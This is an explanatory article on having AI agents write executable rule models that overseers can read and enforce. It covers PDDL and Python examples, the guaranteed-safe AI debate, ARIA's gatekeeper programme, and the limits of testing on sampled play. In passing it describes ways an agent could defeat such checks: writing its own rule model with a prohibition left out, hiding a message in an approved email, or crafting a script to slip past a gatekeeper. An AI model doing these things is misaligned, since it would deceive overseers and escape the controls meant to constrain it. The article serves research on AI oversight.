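# Having AI agents write executable rule models that overseers can check

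## What an executable rule model is and how it checks an action

An executable rule model is a program or formal specification in which an AI system writes the rules of an environment, such as a board game, a warehouse or a company's refund system. It specifies which actions are legal in each situation and what each action does. The AI system that writes it is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants. Because the rules are in a file, an overseer can read and test them. The overseer can also use them to restrict an AI agent, which is a system that acts in an environment instead of only answering questions. Ordinary software can then block a forbidden action before the agent carries it out. Some AI safety proposals require an auditable world model of this kind.

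A language model can also simulate the environment directly, by predicting what happens after a given action in a given situation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this usual approach with WorldCoder, a 2024 agent that writes its model of the world as a Python program. The program then runs without further calls to the language model. This helps an overseer because the program gives the same answer every time and anyone can trace why. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, also says the approach needs rules that are fixed and expressible in code, as they are for games, software tools and app screens but not for everyday common sense.

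Direct prediction also seems to be weaker at determining which actions are legal, which is what an overseer most needs to know. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) tested four language models by giving them the formal rules of 35 games. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced a fully correct next state in over 95% of cases on average, but listing the legal actions was noticeably harder.

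### A locked room, written twice

Suppose an agent starts in a hall with a key on a hook and has to get into the room behind the hall's locked door.

The *state* is all the information needed to apply the rules at the present moment. Here it is a set of facts, initially {in-hall, locked, key-on-hook}. An *action* is something the agent can try: take-key, unlock or enter. The *legal-action function* takes a state and returns the actions allowed in it, so at the start it returns only take-key. The *transition function* takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The *termination test* checks whether the episode is over, which here means checking whether the state contains in-room.

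In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, a Google DeepMind study, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) ask a language model to write these same parts as Python functions, including `get_legal_actions` and `apply_action`. A special player number, −4, marks the end of the game. Their games also need functions for the score and for what each player can see.

This is the unlock action in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for planning problems:

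```
(:action unlock
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (locked) (holding-key))
  :effect (and (unlocked) (not (locked))))
```

The *precondition* is what must be true before the agent may take the action, and the *effect* is what the action changes. *Large Language Models as Planning Domain Generators* (Oswald, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual formal reading, in which each action a has a set of preconditions pre(a), a set of facts it adds, add(a), and a set of facts it removes, del(a). The action is applicable in state s if pre(a) ⊆ s, and applying it yields the state (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a). Suppose the agent has taken the key and the state is {in-hall, locked, holding-key}. Both preconditions of the unlock action are in this set, so the agent may take it. The action removes locked and adds unlocked, which makes the new state {in-hall, unlocked, holding-key}. Facts not listed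 in the effect stay the same.

A Python version of the legality rules might look like this:

```
def is_legal(state, action):
    if action == "take-key":
        return "key-on-hook" in state
    if action == "unlock":
        return "locked" in state and "holding-key" in state
    if action == "enter":
        return "in-hall" in state and "unlocked" in state
    return False
```

The function covers preconditions only; effects belong in the transition function. Its last line refuses any action that no rule mentions.

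A rule model can count an action as legal even if the action will fail. *Representing and Reasoning About the Rules of General Games With Imperfect Information* (Schiffel and Thielscher, 2014) describes a version of tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's marks. A player may legally try a square that the opponent has already taken. The attempt fails, the player learns that it failed, and the rules treat this as ordinary play. Whoever writes a rule model for an agent also has to decide whether an action's legality depends on its success, since an overseer may want to forbid an attempt whether or not it would succeed.

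### Searching it, consulting it, reading it

A *planner* is a search program that uses the rule model to choose actions by looking ahead. In the locked room, it gets the legal actions from the rule model, applies each one, repeats this in the resulting states, and returns the plan take-key, unlock, enter. For larger games, Lehrach and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many possible continuations inside the rule model and favours moves that tended to lead to good outcomes. Their agent runs 1,000 simulations before each move. An error in how the rule model handles any state the search visits can change the move it picks, and the search visits many states that no one has recorded.

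A *legality check* requires much less of the rule model. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) starts from a chess competition in which 78% of the losses of one language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, were due to illegal moves. In the paper's main set-up, the language model proposes a move and a Python function, `is_legal_action(board, action)`, returns true or false. If it returns false, the program prompts the language model again with a warning that the last move was illegal. Lou and colleagues consider it unnecessary to write the full transition function of a complex game. That seems right for a one-step check, which reads the real state of the hall and never has to predict the next one. But such a check can't predict where a series of individually legal actions will lead.

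A person can check the rule model by reading it, without running it. This is easy for the unlock action, since the reader only has to compare two conditions with what they know about doors. It is harder for the generated chess code in *AutoHarness*, which has helper functions that translate square names into grid positions, find the king and work out which pieces are under attack. A reader has to follow all of these functions before agreeing that a given move is legal.

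### Permissive and restrictive errors

Now delete the condition about the key:

```
  :precondition (locked)
```

The matching Python line is then just `return "locked" in state`. The rule model now allows unlock at the start, when the key is still on its hook. This is a *permissive error*, which means the rule model allows an action that the true rules forbid.

For the opposite mistake, give the hall a lamp that the agent can't control, and put the fact light-on in the state whenever the lamp is lit. The real lock works perfectly well in the dark. Suppose the language model writes this anyway:

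```
  :precondition (and (locked) (holding-key) (light-on))
```

The rule model now refuses an agent standing in a dark hall with the key in hand. This is a *restrictive error*, in which the rule model refuses an action that the true rules allow. If T(s) is the set of actions that are truly legal in state s, and M(s) is the set that the rule model allows, a permissive error is an action in M(s) but not in T(s), and a restrictive error is an action in T(s) but not in M(s). One rule model can contain both kinds of error, even within the same action.

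Restrictive errors are easier for an overseer to notice than permissive ones. When the agent stops at a door it should be able to open, someone asks why and finds the line about the lamp in the log. The error wastes time and perhaps tempts people to switch off a check that keeps getting in the way. With a permissive error, the check approves the action as it does hundreds of others, so the overseer learns of the error only from its consequences, if at all.

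When a rule model omits a condition, physical limits may still stop the agent. For example, it can't unlock a door without the key, whatever the model permits. This protection exists only for rules that describe what is physically possible, which are the rules PDDL was designed to express. The language's original manual, *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), describes it as intended to express the "physics" of a domain, without advice about what to do. But most of what an overseer wants to forbid is physically possible. If only the duty manager may enter a room and the door has no lock, a rule model that omits this condition removes the only barrier.

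Planners make permissive errors worse. Under the true rules, the shortest way into the room takes three actions. With the key condition deleted, a planner looking for the shortest route will choose a two-action plan, unlock and enter, which fails under the true rules. With the needless lamp condition, the same planner finds no plan when the hall is dark.

It is also easier than one might expect to make a permissive error, the dangerous kind, by forgetting one condition out of a long list. According to Ghallab and colleagues, a PDDL action with no stated precondition is always executable. Forgetting a whole action gives a restrictive error, because the agent can't use an action the rule model doesn't list.

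Planning researchers have their own terms for this distinction. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) defines an action model as safe if every action it allows, in any state, is also applicable under the real rules and leads to exactly the same next state. This definition rules out permissive errors and wrong effects but allows any number of restrictive errors, so a model that refuses every action is safe. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) uses the terms sound and complete. A sound model's plans always work in reality, but the model often rules out other plans that would also work. A complete model allows a plan for every problem that can really be solved, but its plans may fail.

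Wrong effects can cause legality errors a step later. Suppose the effect of take-key leaves out holding-key. If the check tracks the state from its own predictions, it will record the agent as having no key and wrongly reject the action of unlocking the door. A check that observes the real hall before every action avoids this error.

### From hand-written rules to language models as authors

People wrote rule models by hand for decades. In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built STRIPS, a planner whose input language described actions by their preconditions and effects. In 1998 a committee chaired by Drew McDermott created PDDL, a common notation for a competition, so that researchers could compare planners on the same problems. The first version could also express safety constraints, but the subset that Fahiem Bacchus selected for the 2000 competition omitted them along with other unused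 features, according to *PDDL papers*, a list on the site of the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling (ICAPS). Maria Fox and Derek Long later extended the language to numbers and to actions that take time, according to ICAPS's *PDDL2.1*.

The Game Description Language (GDL) was developed for another contest, begun in 2005, in which programs receive the rules of an unfamiliar game and must play it without human help. A GDL description is a set of logical rules that use a few keywords: *init* for the starting position, *legal* for permitted moves, *does* for the move a player makes, and *next* for what holds afterwards. The locked room would need a line such as `legal(agent, unlock) :- true(locked), true(holding_key)`. Anything the rules don't imply counts as false, so a move is illegal unless a *legal* rule permits it. Schiffel and Thielscher extended the language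 to dice, shuffled cards and hidden hands by adding two keywords, *random* and *sees*.

Researchers began using language models to help write rule models around 2024. Oswald and colleagues had them turn descriptions of actions into PDDL, while WorldCoder and *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) had them write Python. A rule model in an ordinary programming language has since been called a *code world model*. The term has other meanings, which complicates searches. Meta's research group FAIR uses it for a language model trained to predict what programs do when they run, and *Code World Model* (2026) uses it for a coding agent that steers a video generator. The 2026 paper fairly presents WorldCoder and related work as evidence that people can inspect, test and revise world rules once they are in code.

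### The write-test-repair loop

Lehrach and colleagues describe the usual way of producing a rule model. Their agent first plays a few complete games with random moves. At each step it records the state, what the players observe, the rewards and the list of legal actions. The language model then receives five of these recordings, along with the rules in plain English, and writes the code.

A program then turns every recorded step into unit tests, which automatically compare the code's output with the recording. When a test fails, the language model receives the error message, repairs the code and tries again. The share of tests that pass is the *transition accuracy*. The loop ends when this reaches 100% or the budget runs out. The tree-search version has a budget of 500 calls to the language model. It keeps many drafts and chooses which one to repair next, favouring those that pass more tests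 or have had few repairs. A simpler version uses a single conversation. In both versions, agreement with the recordings is the *acceptance test*, which a rule model must pass before anyone uses it.

Suppose the locked room's only recording is one successful run with the lamp on: take-key, unlock, enter. The recording lists take-key as the only legal action at the first step. The draft that omits the key condition returns both take-key and unlock, so the test fails, and the mismatch gives the language model enough information to restore the missing condition. The draft with the needless lamp condition passes every test because the recording doesn't include a dark hall.

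If the recording held only the actions taken and their results, without the list of legal alternatives, the draft that leaves out the key requirement would also pass, because nobody in the recording tries the door without the key.

The scoring can also favour wrongly refusing legal moves over wrongly approving illegal ones. In *AutoHarness*, the language model writes one function that proposes moves and another that judges whether they are legal. Ten copies of a game run side by side for up to 1,000 steps, and a run stops as soon as the code makes an illegal move or crashes. If the judging function approved a move that the game rejects, the language model revises both functions. If the judging function correctly refused the move, the language model revises only the proposing function. Lou and colleagues describe no repair for a legal move that the judging function wrongly refuses, and the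 score is the share of attempted moves that were legal. A judging function that approved one legal move in each position and refused all the others would therefore score 100%. That may be good enough to keep a chess program from forfeiting, but an overseer could not conclude from the score that the function matches the rules of the game.

### Who holds the true rules

The available checks depend on where the true rules are. The easiest case is having a *reference engine*, a trusted implementation that testers can query about any state. Lehrach and colleagues use OpenSpiel, a library of games, as their engine and compare their finished rule models with it on 10,000 steps from games outside the original recordings. A tester with an engine can also look for both kinds of error deliberately, by setting up a dark hall or a missing key and comparing the model's list of legal actions with the engine's.

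Oswald and colleagues similarly compare generated rules with a trusted PDDL domain by swapping plans. They test plans that work under the generated rules against the trusted ones, then do the reverse. In the locked room example, the two-step plan from the draft without the key condition fails at its first action under the true rules. The true three-step plan fails in a dark hall under the draft with the lamp condition. A failed swap proves that the two sets of rules differ, but a successful one only shows that they agree on the plans tested. All such experiments are somewhat artificial, since an overseer with a trusted engine could use it to check legality directly. They are useful for measuring how well language models write rules, a skill needed where no engine exists.

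One such place is an organisation with a written policy. "Only staff on duty may unlock the store room" is a true rule, but nobody can run it until someone decides which facts in the state amount to being on duty, and whether a person on a lunch break still counts. The question is then *faithfulness*, or whether the formal rule means what the person who stated the requirement meant. Tests help less here, because whoever writes them has to interpret the same sentence. If the language model writes both the rule and the tests, a single misreading can affect both.

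Sometimes nobody has the rules, and the agent can learn them only from how the environment responds to its actions. WorldCoder refines its program this way. An agent can learn that a door needs a key by trying it without one, but it shouldn't learn which bank transfers are forbidden by attempting them. Rules that wrongly forbid an action are also hard to correct, because an agent that obeys its own rule model never tries the action and so never finds out that it is allowed.

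Hidden information further limits what can be tested. Lehrach and colleagues study what they call the closed deck, where the recordings contain only what one player saw and did. They have to drop every test that compares one hidden state with the next. They can still test whether the code reproduces that player's observations and moves, and whether randomly played games finish without crashing. If the recordings of a poker game never reveal the opponent's cards, no test can compare the code's account of that hand with the real one.

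## The argument for requiring auditable models of the environment

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio, Russell and others (2024), makes the fullest case for requiring such a model. It proposes three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the outputs meet the specification according to the world model, or at least bounds the probability that they don't. The AI system can stay a black box, because its outputs take effect only if the verifier approves them.

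In the locked-room example, "the key opens the door" belongs to the world model and "only the duty manager may enter" belongs to the safety specification. The verifier takes the agent's plan, works out the state after each action, and rejects the plan if anyone other than the duty manager would end up inside. An executable rule model usually mixes the two, because a precondition can express either a physical fact or a prohibition.

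### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world modelling by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The right-hand column applies their scale to the locked room.

| Level | World model | In the locked room |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | An agent with experience of doors and no written rules |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts what happens after "unlock" |
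| 2 | A trained generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it takes human-made models seriously enough | A network that proposes many possible rule sets and gives a locksmith's own account a fair probability |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models, perhaps machine-made, that human experts have fully audited | A rule model that a locksmith has checked line by line |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physics | Rules with a proof that they follow from the mechanics of the lock |
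| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | A guarantee that holds however the lock behaves |

A language model that writes programs describing the environment could reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit the programs. The same file can therefore move up the scale once an expert has checked it. Writing the rules in Python makes an audit possible but doesn't ensure that anyone does one. Dalrymple and colleagues have in mind programs that assign probabilities to outcomes, though most game rules and PDDL domains don't need probabilities.

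### From an explicit model to a requirement

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that thorough testing of an agent can't replace an auditable model of its environment. They point out that testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, and users still got around its safety precautions within a day. They also compare AI with civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the collapse rate later fell below 0.4% per decade as engineers developed better theory.

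Condensed, the argument runs like this:

- Testing alone can't give enough confidence in an agent whose mistakes could be catastrophic.
- Any stronger assurance depends on assumptions about how the environment responds to the agent.
- If those assumptions are in an explicit file, outsiders can read it, test it, track its versions and enforce it with ordinary software, all without trusting its author.
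- If the assumptions are inside a trained network, outsiders can test them but can't read them.
- Developers of such agents should therefore have to supply an explicit model, and the agent should act only through a check against it.

Being able to check a model without trusting its author matters most between parties who don't trust each other. Dalrymple and colleagues point to nuclear treaties, which several countries ratified partly because each could verify what the others were doing. A regulator could likewise challenge a developer's stated assumptions without access to the AI system's internals. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-author, goes further in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. He would make it illegal to build artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them.

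Other papers have taken up the technical part of the idea. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction, but notes that they "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn models that predict well and that people can analyse formally.

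The argument doesn't quite establish that an explicit world model is necessary. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that researchers might instead extract a readable version of the agent's own decision procedure and prove things about that. They say this could be easier or harder than building a readable world model, depending on the domain, and that only experience can settle which. It might be harder in chess, for example, because the rules are simpler than a strategy for playing well.

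### A proof covers only the model

On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) uses the incident to argue that a proof of correctness would not have helped. The software could have matched its specification and still raised the alarm, because its designers had left the moon out of their model. Smith wanted computer scientists to call what such proofs establish "relative consistency", because they show only that two formal descriptions agree. Simulations have the same limitation, because people build them from models too.

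Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that guaranteed-safety proposals only move the problem, because a developer with a proof still has to show that the world model matches the world. Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, collected and answered such criticisms in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). In one of them, Andrew Dickson points out that engineers verified the onboard software of the Perseverance Mars lander but proved nothing about the landing.

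Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model. She mainly replies that a model can be imprecise and still be safe to rely on, if it allows for everything the real system might do. If nobody knows whether the lock jams in cold weather, the model should include both possibilities, and the verifier should accept only plans that are safe either way. Formal-methods researchers call such a model a *sound overapproximation*. It reduces permissive errors but increases restrictive ones. If the model allows for anything, the verifier will reject almost every plan. Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on Ammann's response, called it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible.

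Dalrymple and colleagues also show how doubt about the model should weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proven safe over n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1%, that bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. This is a good reason to verify short stretches of action and then check again, which they also recommend on other grounds. The proof can't supply ε, so someone has to estimate it. Agustín Martínez Suñé, now science and technology lead of the British programme built on these ideas, stresses that the approach never depended on a failure rate of zero.

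Ammann would also add a runtime monitor, which compares what happens with what the model predicted and switches to a cautious backup controller when they differ. This works well for mistakes about physical facts, such as when the rule model predicts that the key will open the door and the door stays shut. It is much less useful for missing prohibitions. If the rule model omits the rule about the duty manager, the agent walks into the room as predicted, and the monitor detects no mismatch.

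A verified output can also contain more than the model describes. A rule model may establish that the agent is allowed to email a customer without covering a message hidden in the email. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the approved solution is the only correct one, which leaves the AI system with one bit of influence, the choice to give the answer or withhold it. A commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work could meet that condition, which writing emails surely couldn't.

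### Open environments

Ammann also quotes the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich, who thinks nobody can prove safety in an open world, because a proof would require a perfect account of what one doesn't know. She concedes that she doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, since natural language is too open to specify. She recommends it for domains with well-understood science and no chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds is frustrated that advocates talk about closed domains when asked if the plan is feasible, but about dangerous general AI when asked why it matters.

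The dispute over DNA synthesis illustrates a more modest version. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an AI system that verifies, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a set bound. Hatfield-Dodds objects that biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, replies that his related proposal with Tegmark doesn't require this knowledge. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would make only those.

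That claim is much narrower and much more convincing. The board still has to judge what is dangerous, but the check only has to compare an order with a list. Many of the rules an organisation would give an agent are similar. For example, somebody chose the 500-dollar limit on refunds, so a model of that rule can be complete even though nobody can model the customers. Open environments cause more trouble for rules that refer to consequences, such as "don't do anything that would harm the customer".

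### What theorems say about gatekeepers

Two papers from November 2026 give a mathematical version of the worry. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. Its rule is that a program must never open a certain safe. One program searches the even numbers above two for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and opens the safe only if it finds one. This program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still unsettled when the paper appeared. More generally, running an unsafe program for long enough will show that it is unsafe, but no set of rules with machine-checkable evidence can approve every safe program without also approving some unsafe ones. If the program's running time is limited, a checker can always determine whether it is safe within that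 limit, but a checker that is never wrong must sometimes work for about as long as the program would run.

In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove a similar result for language models connected to a general-purpose computer. No algorithm can always predict whether such an agent will run a program that behaves like a known dangerous one. Limits on memory and running time make the question decidable, but there is no known efficient way to answer it in general. They add that guaranteed-safety schemes work only if someone can specify the danger first.

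These results don't rule out a legality check in the locked room, because the check looks up one action in a known state and doesn't have to predict everything a program might do. The results do apply once the listed actions include "run this script", which is an ordinary action for a coding agent.

Even then a gatekeeper can be useful. Let P be the programs it may admit and O the ones it must admit. Pérez-Acle shows that the gatekeeper can always reach a correct verdict if there is a set A, with O ⊆ A ⊆ P, whose membership an algorithm can decide. A gatekeeper that admits exactly the programs in A never admits one it shouldn't, and the only permissible programs it rejects are ones that nobody is entitled to run. The share of safe programs it rejects depends on how crude its rule is. In an exhaustive study of tiny systems, a rule that admitted only systems with no forbidden operation anywhere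 let through 71.9% of the safe systems with three states, but 47.3% of those with five.

Ordinary programs rarely cause the problem the theorems describe. Among 2.2 million random programs, running each for 128 steps caught every program known to be unsafe. This is only mildly reassuring, because an agent trying to get a script past a gatekeeper wouldn't write it at random.

### Explicit but too long to read

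A model written as a million lines of Python would be explicit, but no overseer would read it. Dalrymple and colleagues partly anticipate this problem. They doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable, and suggest that the model instead allow each person a range of possible behaviour. They also point out that nobody needs to read a long proof, because a few hundred lines of trusted code can check it.

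This shortcut doesn't work for the rules themselves. A proof checker can confirm that a plan obeys a rule model, but it can't detect whether the model is missing a rule. As Smith observed, formal specifications tend to be complicated and as prone to errors as programs. The comparison with chess shows only that rules are easier to read than a strategy, and they may still be too hard to read. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study of online banking software, a reviewer checked the specification but didn't read the generated code. The method mostly worked, but once specifications grew past a few pages, the AI sometimes dropped sections without saying so.

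Splitting the rules into small modules should help overseers check them, and software can generate test cases that expose strange consequences. Careful reading may not be enough, given the finding in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026).

### The same author for the rules and the actions

Suppose the agent trying to get into the locked room also writes the rule model. It could leave out the key condition on purpose, or it could misunderstand the lock and make the same mistake in both the rules and its plan. Either way, the plan would pass the check. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) presents language models' ability to write specifications as well as code as an opportunity, because software can then verify one against the other. But agreement between the two is weak evidence when the same model wrote both, because the specification is then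 not an external reference. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) argues that AI systems reviewing AI-written code tend to repeat each other's errors, and that an executable specification prevents this only by providing such a reference.

Honest mistakes are common enough to make this a practical problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that translations from ordinary language into formal notation usually have correct syntax but often have the wrong meaning, so verification based on them risks false assurance. *claimcheck* (2026) gives the example of a sorting specification that requires only that the output be in increasing order, which a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy.

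The usual remedy is to separate the roles. In *claimcheck*, one language model describes the specification in plain English without seeing the original requirement, and another compares the description with the requirement. *Containment Verification* (2026) uses an information barrier to stop specifications from merely restating the code they are supposed to constrain. In its experiments, one specification still passed every check but left the running system's safety unmonitored. Ammann advises having AI systems assist human experts, because fully automating world modelling would expose the model to the AI's mistakes and possibly its scheming.

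Outsiders can rely on a rule model without trusting its author only if they have an independent source for what the rules should be, such as a reference engine, a written policy or an expert who didn't help write the file. To verify a proof, they need to trust only whoever wrote the proof checker.

### ARIA's gatekeeper programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, turned the idea into a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, directed by David "davidad" Dalrymple. Under its original thesis of early 2024, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to build consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verifying "gatekeeper". One part of the programme would build modelling tools, another would train specialised AI to use them,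 and a third would test the results on real problems.

On November 28, 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced that the agency had stopped choosing a team for the specialised AI, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He thought general-purpose models would probably soon have most of the abilities the team was supposed to develop, and that ARIA would more likely than not have selected nobody.

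ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for applications in physical systems and moved its focus to cybersecurity. Its *Safeguarded AI* page says that progress in AI had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". ARIA had hoped to demonstrate a safer way of offering powerful AI than a general chat service, but companies were already offering powerful AI that way. In May 2026 Ammann, who had taken over as director, published the second version of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. It moves £18 million from training AI to building tools, and says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

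None of these reasons is that a gatekeeper was tried and failed. The prospect of a requirement has weakened most, because ARIA no longer expects governments to agree on one in time. The technical case may even be stronger, because AI systems that are good at formal work make world models easier to write. But the idea has also lost an important test. Hatfield-Dodds had called it "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project, and another commenter replied that ARIA's projects would provide the tests. The agency is letting its first round of physical-world projects finish, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, but it has dropped the larger round that was due to follow. Eight cybersecurity projects are sharing £22 million instead. They may show that AI can prove software secure, but they won't show whether it can model a power grid.

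The new thesis keeps much of the original emphasis on auditing. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and their assumptions, so people will have to examine those especially carefully. The planned tools should point out edge cases and hidden assumptions to reviewers. They should also keep a history of each model's versions and, when two edits conflict, identify the constraint that combining them would break. The thesis leaves open how much of this work AI agents can do if people can't trust them blindly.

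## What passing a test on sampled play proves

A rule model that passes its acceptance test agrees with the recordings of random play, but it may still be wrong about rules that never came up in those games. A short calculation gives the chance that any particular rule never came up.

Most of the work on this question comes from one researcher, who published a paper on board and card games in July 2026 and another on simulated physical systems in August. The mathematics applies to any rule model, but the researcher designed most of the games and simulators in the experiments to produce the failure. The experiments therefore show that the failure can happen and how, but not how common it is in rule models that people write for other reasons.

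### The chance of missing a rule

Take the draft for the locked room that needlessly requires the lamp to be on. A random run exposes the mistake only if the agent at some point holds the key in a dark hall while the door is still locked. Let r be the share of random runs in which this happens. One run misses the mistake with probability 1 − r. If the runs are independent, the probability that N of them all miss it is

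(1 − r)ᴺ

which is close to e^(−Nr) when r is small.

The July paper's main case is a tiebreak rule in a small chess variant. The rule decided 76 of 3,000 random games, a rate r of 0.0253. With 40 test games, the chance that none involves the tiebreak is 0.9747⁴⁰, or about 36%. Getting that chance below 1% takes about 180 games, or about 46,000 for a rule that matters in one random game out of 10,000.

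Sometimes no number of games is enough to reveal a missing rule. If every recording of the locked room shows only the duty manager using the door, r is zero for the rule that nobody else may enter, and a rule model without that rule will pass however long the recordings are.

Only fresh games count towards N, so ten rounds of repair against the same 40 recordings still test the program on only 40 games. If the sample misses a rule, even a better language model can't work out that rule from the recordings alone, because a program with the rule and a program without it give identical answers on every recorded step. The language model can still get the rule right if someone has told it the rule, or if it guesses well from what it knows about similar games.

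The same reasoning limits how much error can remain after a pass. If a finished program passes a test on N new random games, then with 95% confidence it would go wrong in at most about 3/N of such games. For 40 games that is 7.5%, and for 300 it is 1%. This bound holds only if the tester draws the games after the program is finished. If the same games were used to repair the program, it may just fit those games, so the bound must be weakened to cover every program of that length that the language model could have written. For a program of 10,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte, this weaker bound doesn't rule out any error rate until the test has about 7,000 games.

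### A tiebreak left out of the rules

The chess variant uses a five-by-five board with infantry, cavalry and a general on each side, and a player wins by capturing the other general. Lehrach and colleagues introduced the base game in their study of code world models. The researcher added one rule, which gives the win to the player with more pieces if both generals are still on the board after 100 moves.

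Before finding a suitable rule, the researcher tried six others, five in Connect Four and one in the chess variant. The rare ones made little difference to good players, and those that did matter came up in at least 12% of random games, so a sample of 40 games would almost always include them. The tiebreak works because random players blunder their generals away early, while competent players manoeuvre. In the base game, about 3% of random games reached the 100-move limit, compared with 43% of games between planners.

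In the main experiment, GPT-5.4-mini wrote the game in Python from one of two rulebooks, one complete and one without the tiebreak. It made 20 attempts per rulebook, each with its own set of random games and up to five rounds of repair. A planner then used each program that reached 100% transition accuracy to play 120 games against an identical planner with the true rules. The *play cost* is how far the first planner's win rate falls below the roughly 50% it would get with the true rules.

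| Rulebook | Programs that passed | Win rate after passing | Play cost (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tiebreak | 9 of 20 | 34.5% | 0.154 (0.135 to 0.173) |
| Complete | 20 of 20 | 47.1% | 0.024 (0.000 to 0.047) |

All nine programs that passed without the tiebreak lost more than they should have. They were written from samples that contained no game decided by the tiebreak. Ten of the 20 samples were like this, and the tenth program written from them failed to reproduce even the ordinary chess rules. The other ten samples did contain such a game, and none of the programs written from them reached 100%. So the test worked whenever the sample contained a game that the tiebreak decided, but half the samples did not. The predicted share without one was 36%, and a difference of this size is not surprising with only 20 samples.

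Some of the 0.154 comes from other flaws in the generated code. To measure the effect of the tiebreak alone, the researcher also wrote a version by hand that was correct except for the tiebreak, and had it play against the true version. Over 4,800 games, including a control group, the performance loss was 0.091. This version agreed with the true rules on at least 98% of the states that the planner's own search visited. A transition accuracy of 98% or 99% is therefore weak evidence that a rule model is good enough to plan with, because the few wrong states may be the ones that decide the game.

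The tiebreak determines who wins, but the same calculation applies to rules about which moves are legal. Sampled play reveals a missing prohibition only if it reaches a state where the prohibition applies. For an organisation's rules, these states are often unusual, such as a refund above the limit or a request from a suspended account.

### Danger as a product

The July paper combines the two quantities in what it calls the danger law:

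danger = play cost × (1 − r)ᴺ

This is the expected loss from a rule missing from the rulebook, given that the rule model will lack it unless the test games reveal it. Changing the move limit changes how often random games reach the tiebreak. The following figures use a play cost of 0.12, a round number within the range of the paper's measurements.

| Move limit | Random games decided by the tiebreak | Chance that 40 games miss it | Danger with 20 games | With 40 | With 80 |
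|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10.7% | 1.1% | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| 80 | 5.6% | 10.0% | 0.038 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 2.5% | 35.8% | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.015 |
| 120 | 1.1% | 63.4% | 0.096 | 0.076 | 0.048 |
| 140 | 0.7% | 76.5% | 0.105 | 0.092 | 0.070 |

The danger is close to zero when the rule is common. As the rule becomes rarer, the danger rises steeply, then levels off near the full loss in play. Doubling the number of test games only shifts the rise towards rarer rules.

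The miss probability follows from a theorem that assumes only that the games are independent. The loss in play was measured for one game, one planner and one opponent. The table treats that loss as constant, which is also an empirical assumption. It seems reasonable here because planners reached the move limit in 18% to 28% of games as the limit rose from 30 to 100 moves, while the share for random players fell from 44% to 7%.

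If two planners use the same random seeds, but one has the true rules and the other a faulty rule model, they make identical moves until one of their searches first consults a state where the two sets of rules differ. The probability that this ever happens during a game is therefore a proved upper limit on how much the faulty model can worsen play. This is a good reason to find out which states a planner consults, because errors in other states can't affect its play.

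The August paper cautions that multiplying the average play cost by the chance of passing is correct only if the two are uncorrelated. When a language model writes the program from the sample, the same sample influences both, so the average should be taken only over the programs that passed.

An overseer would judge a missing rule by the harm it causes, which may have nothing to do with winning. A bank's rule model might omit a check that applies to one transfer in 5,000. If the agent handles only those transfers, the check applies every time, even though it rarely comes up in the recordings.

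### Showing the language model the missing rule

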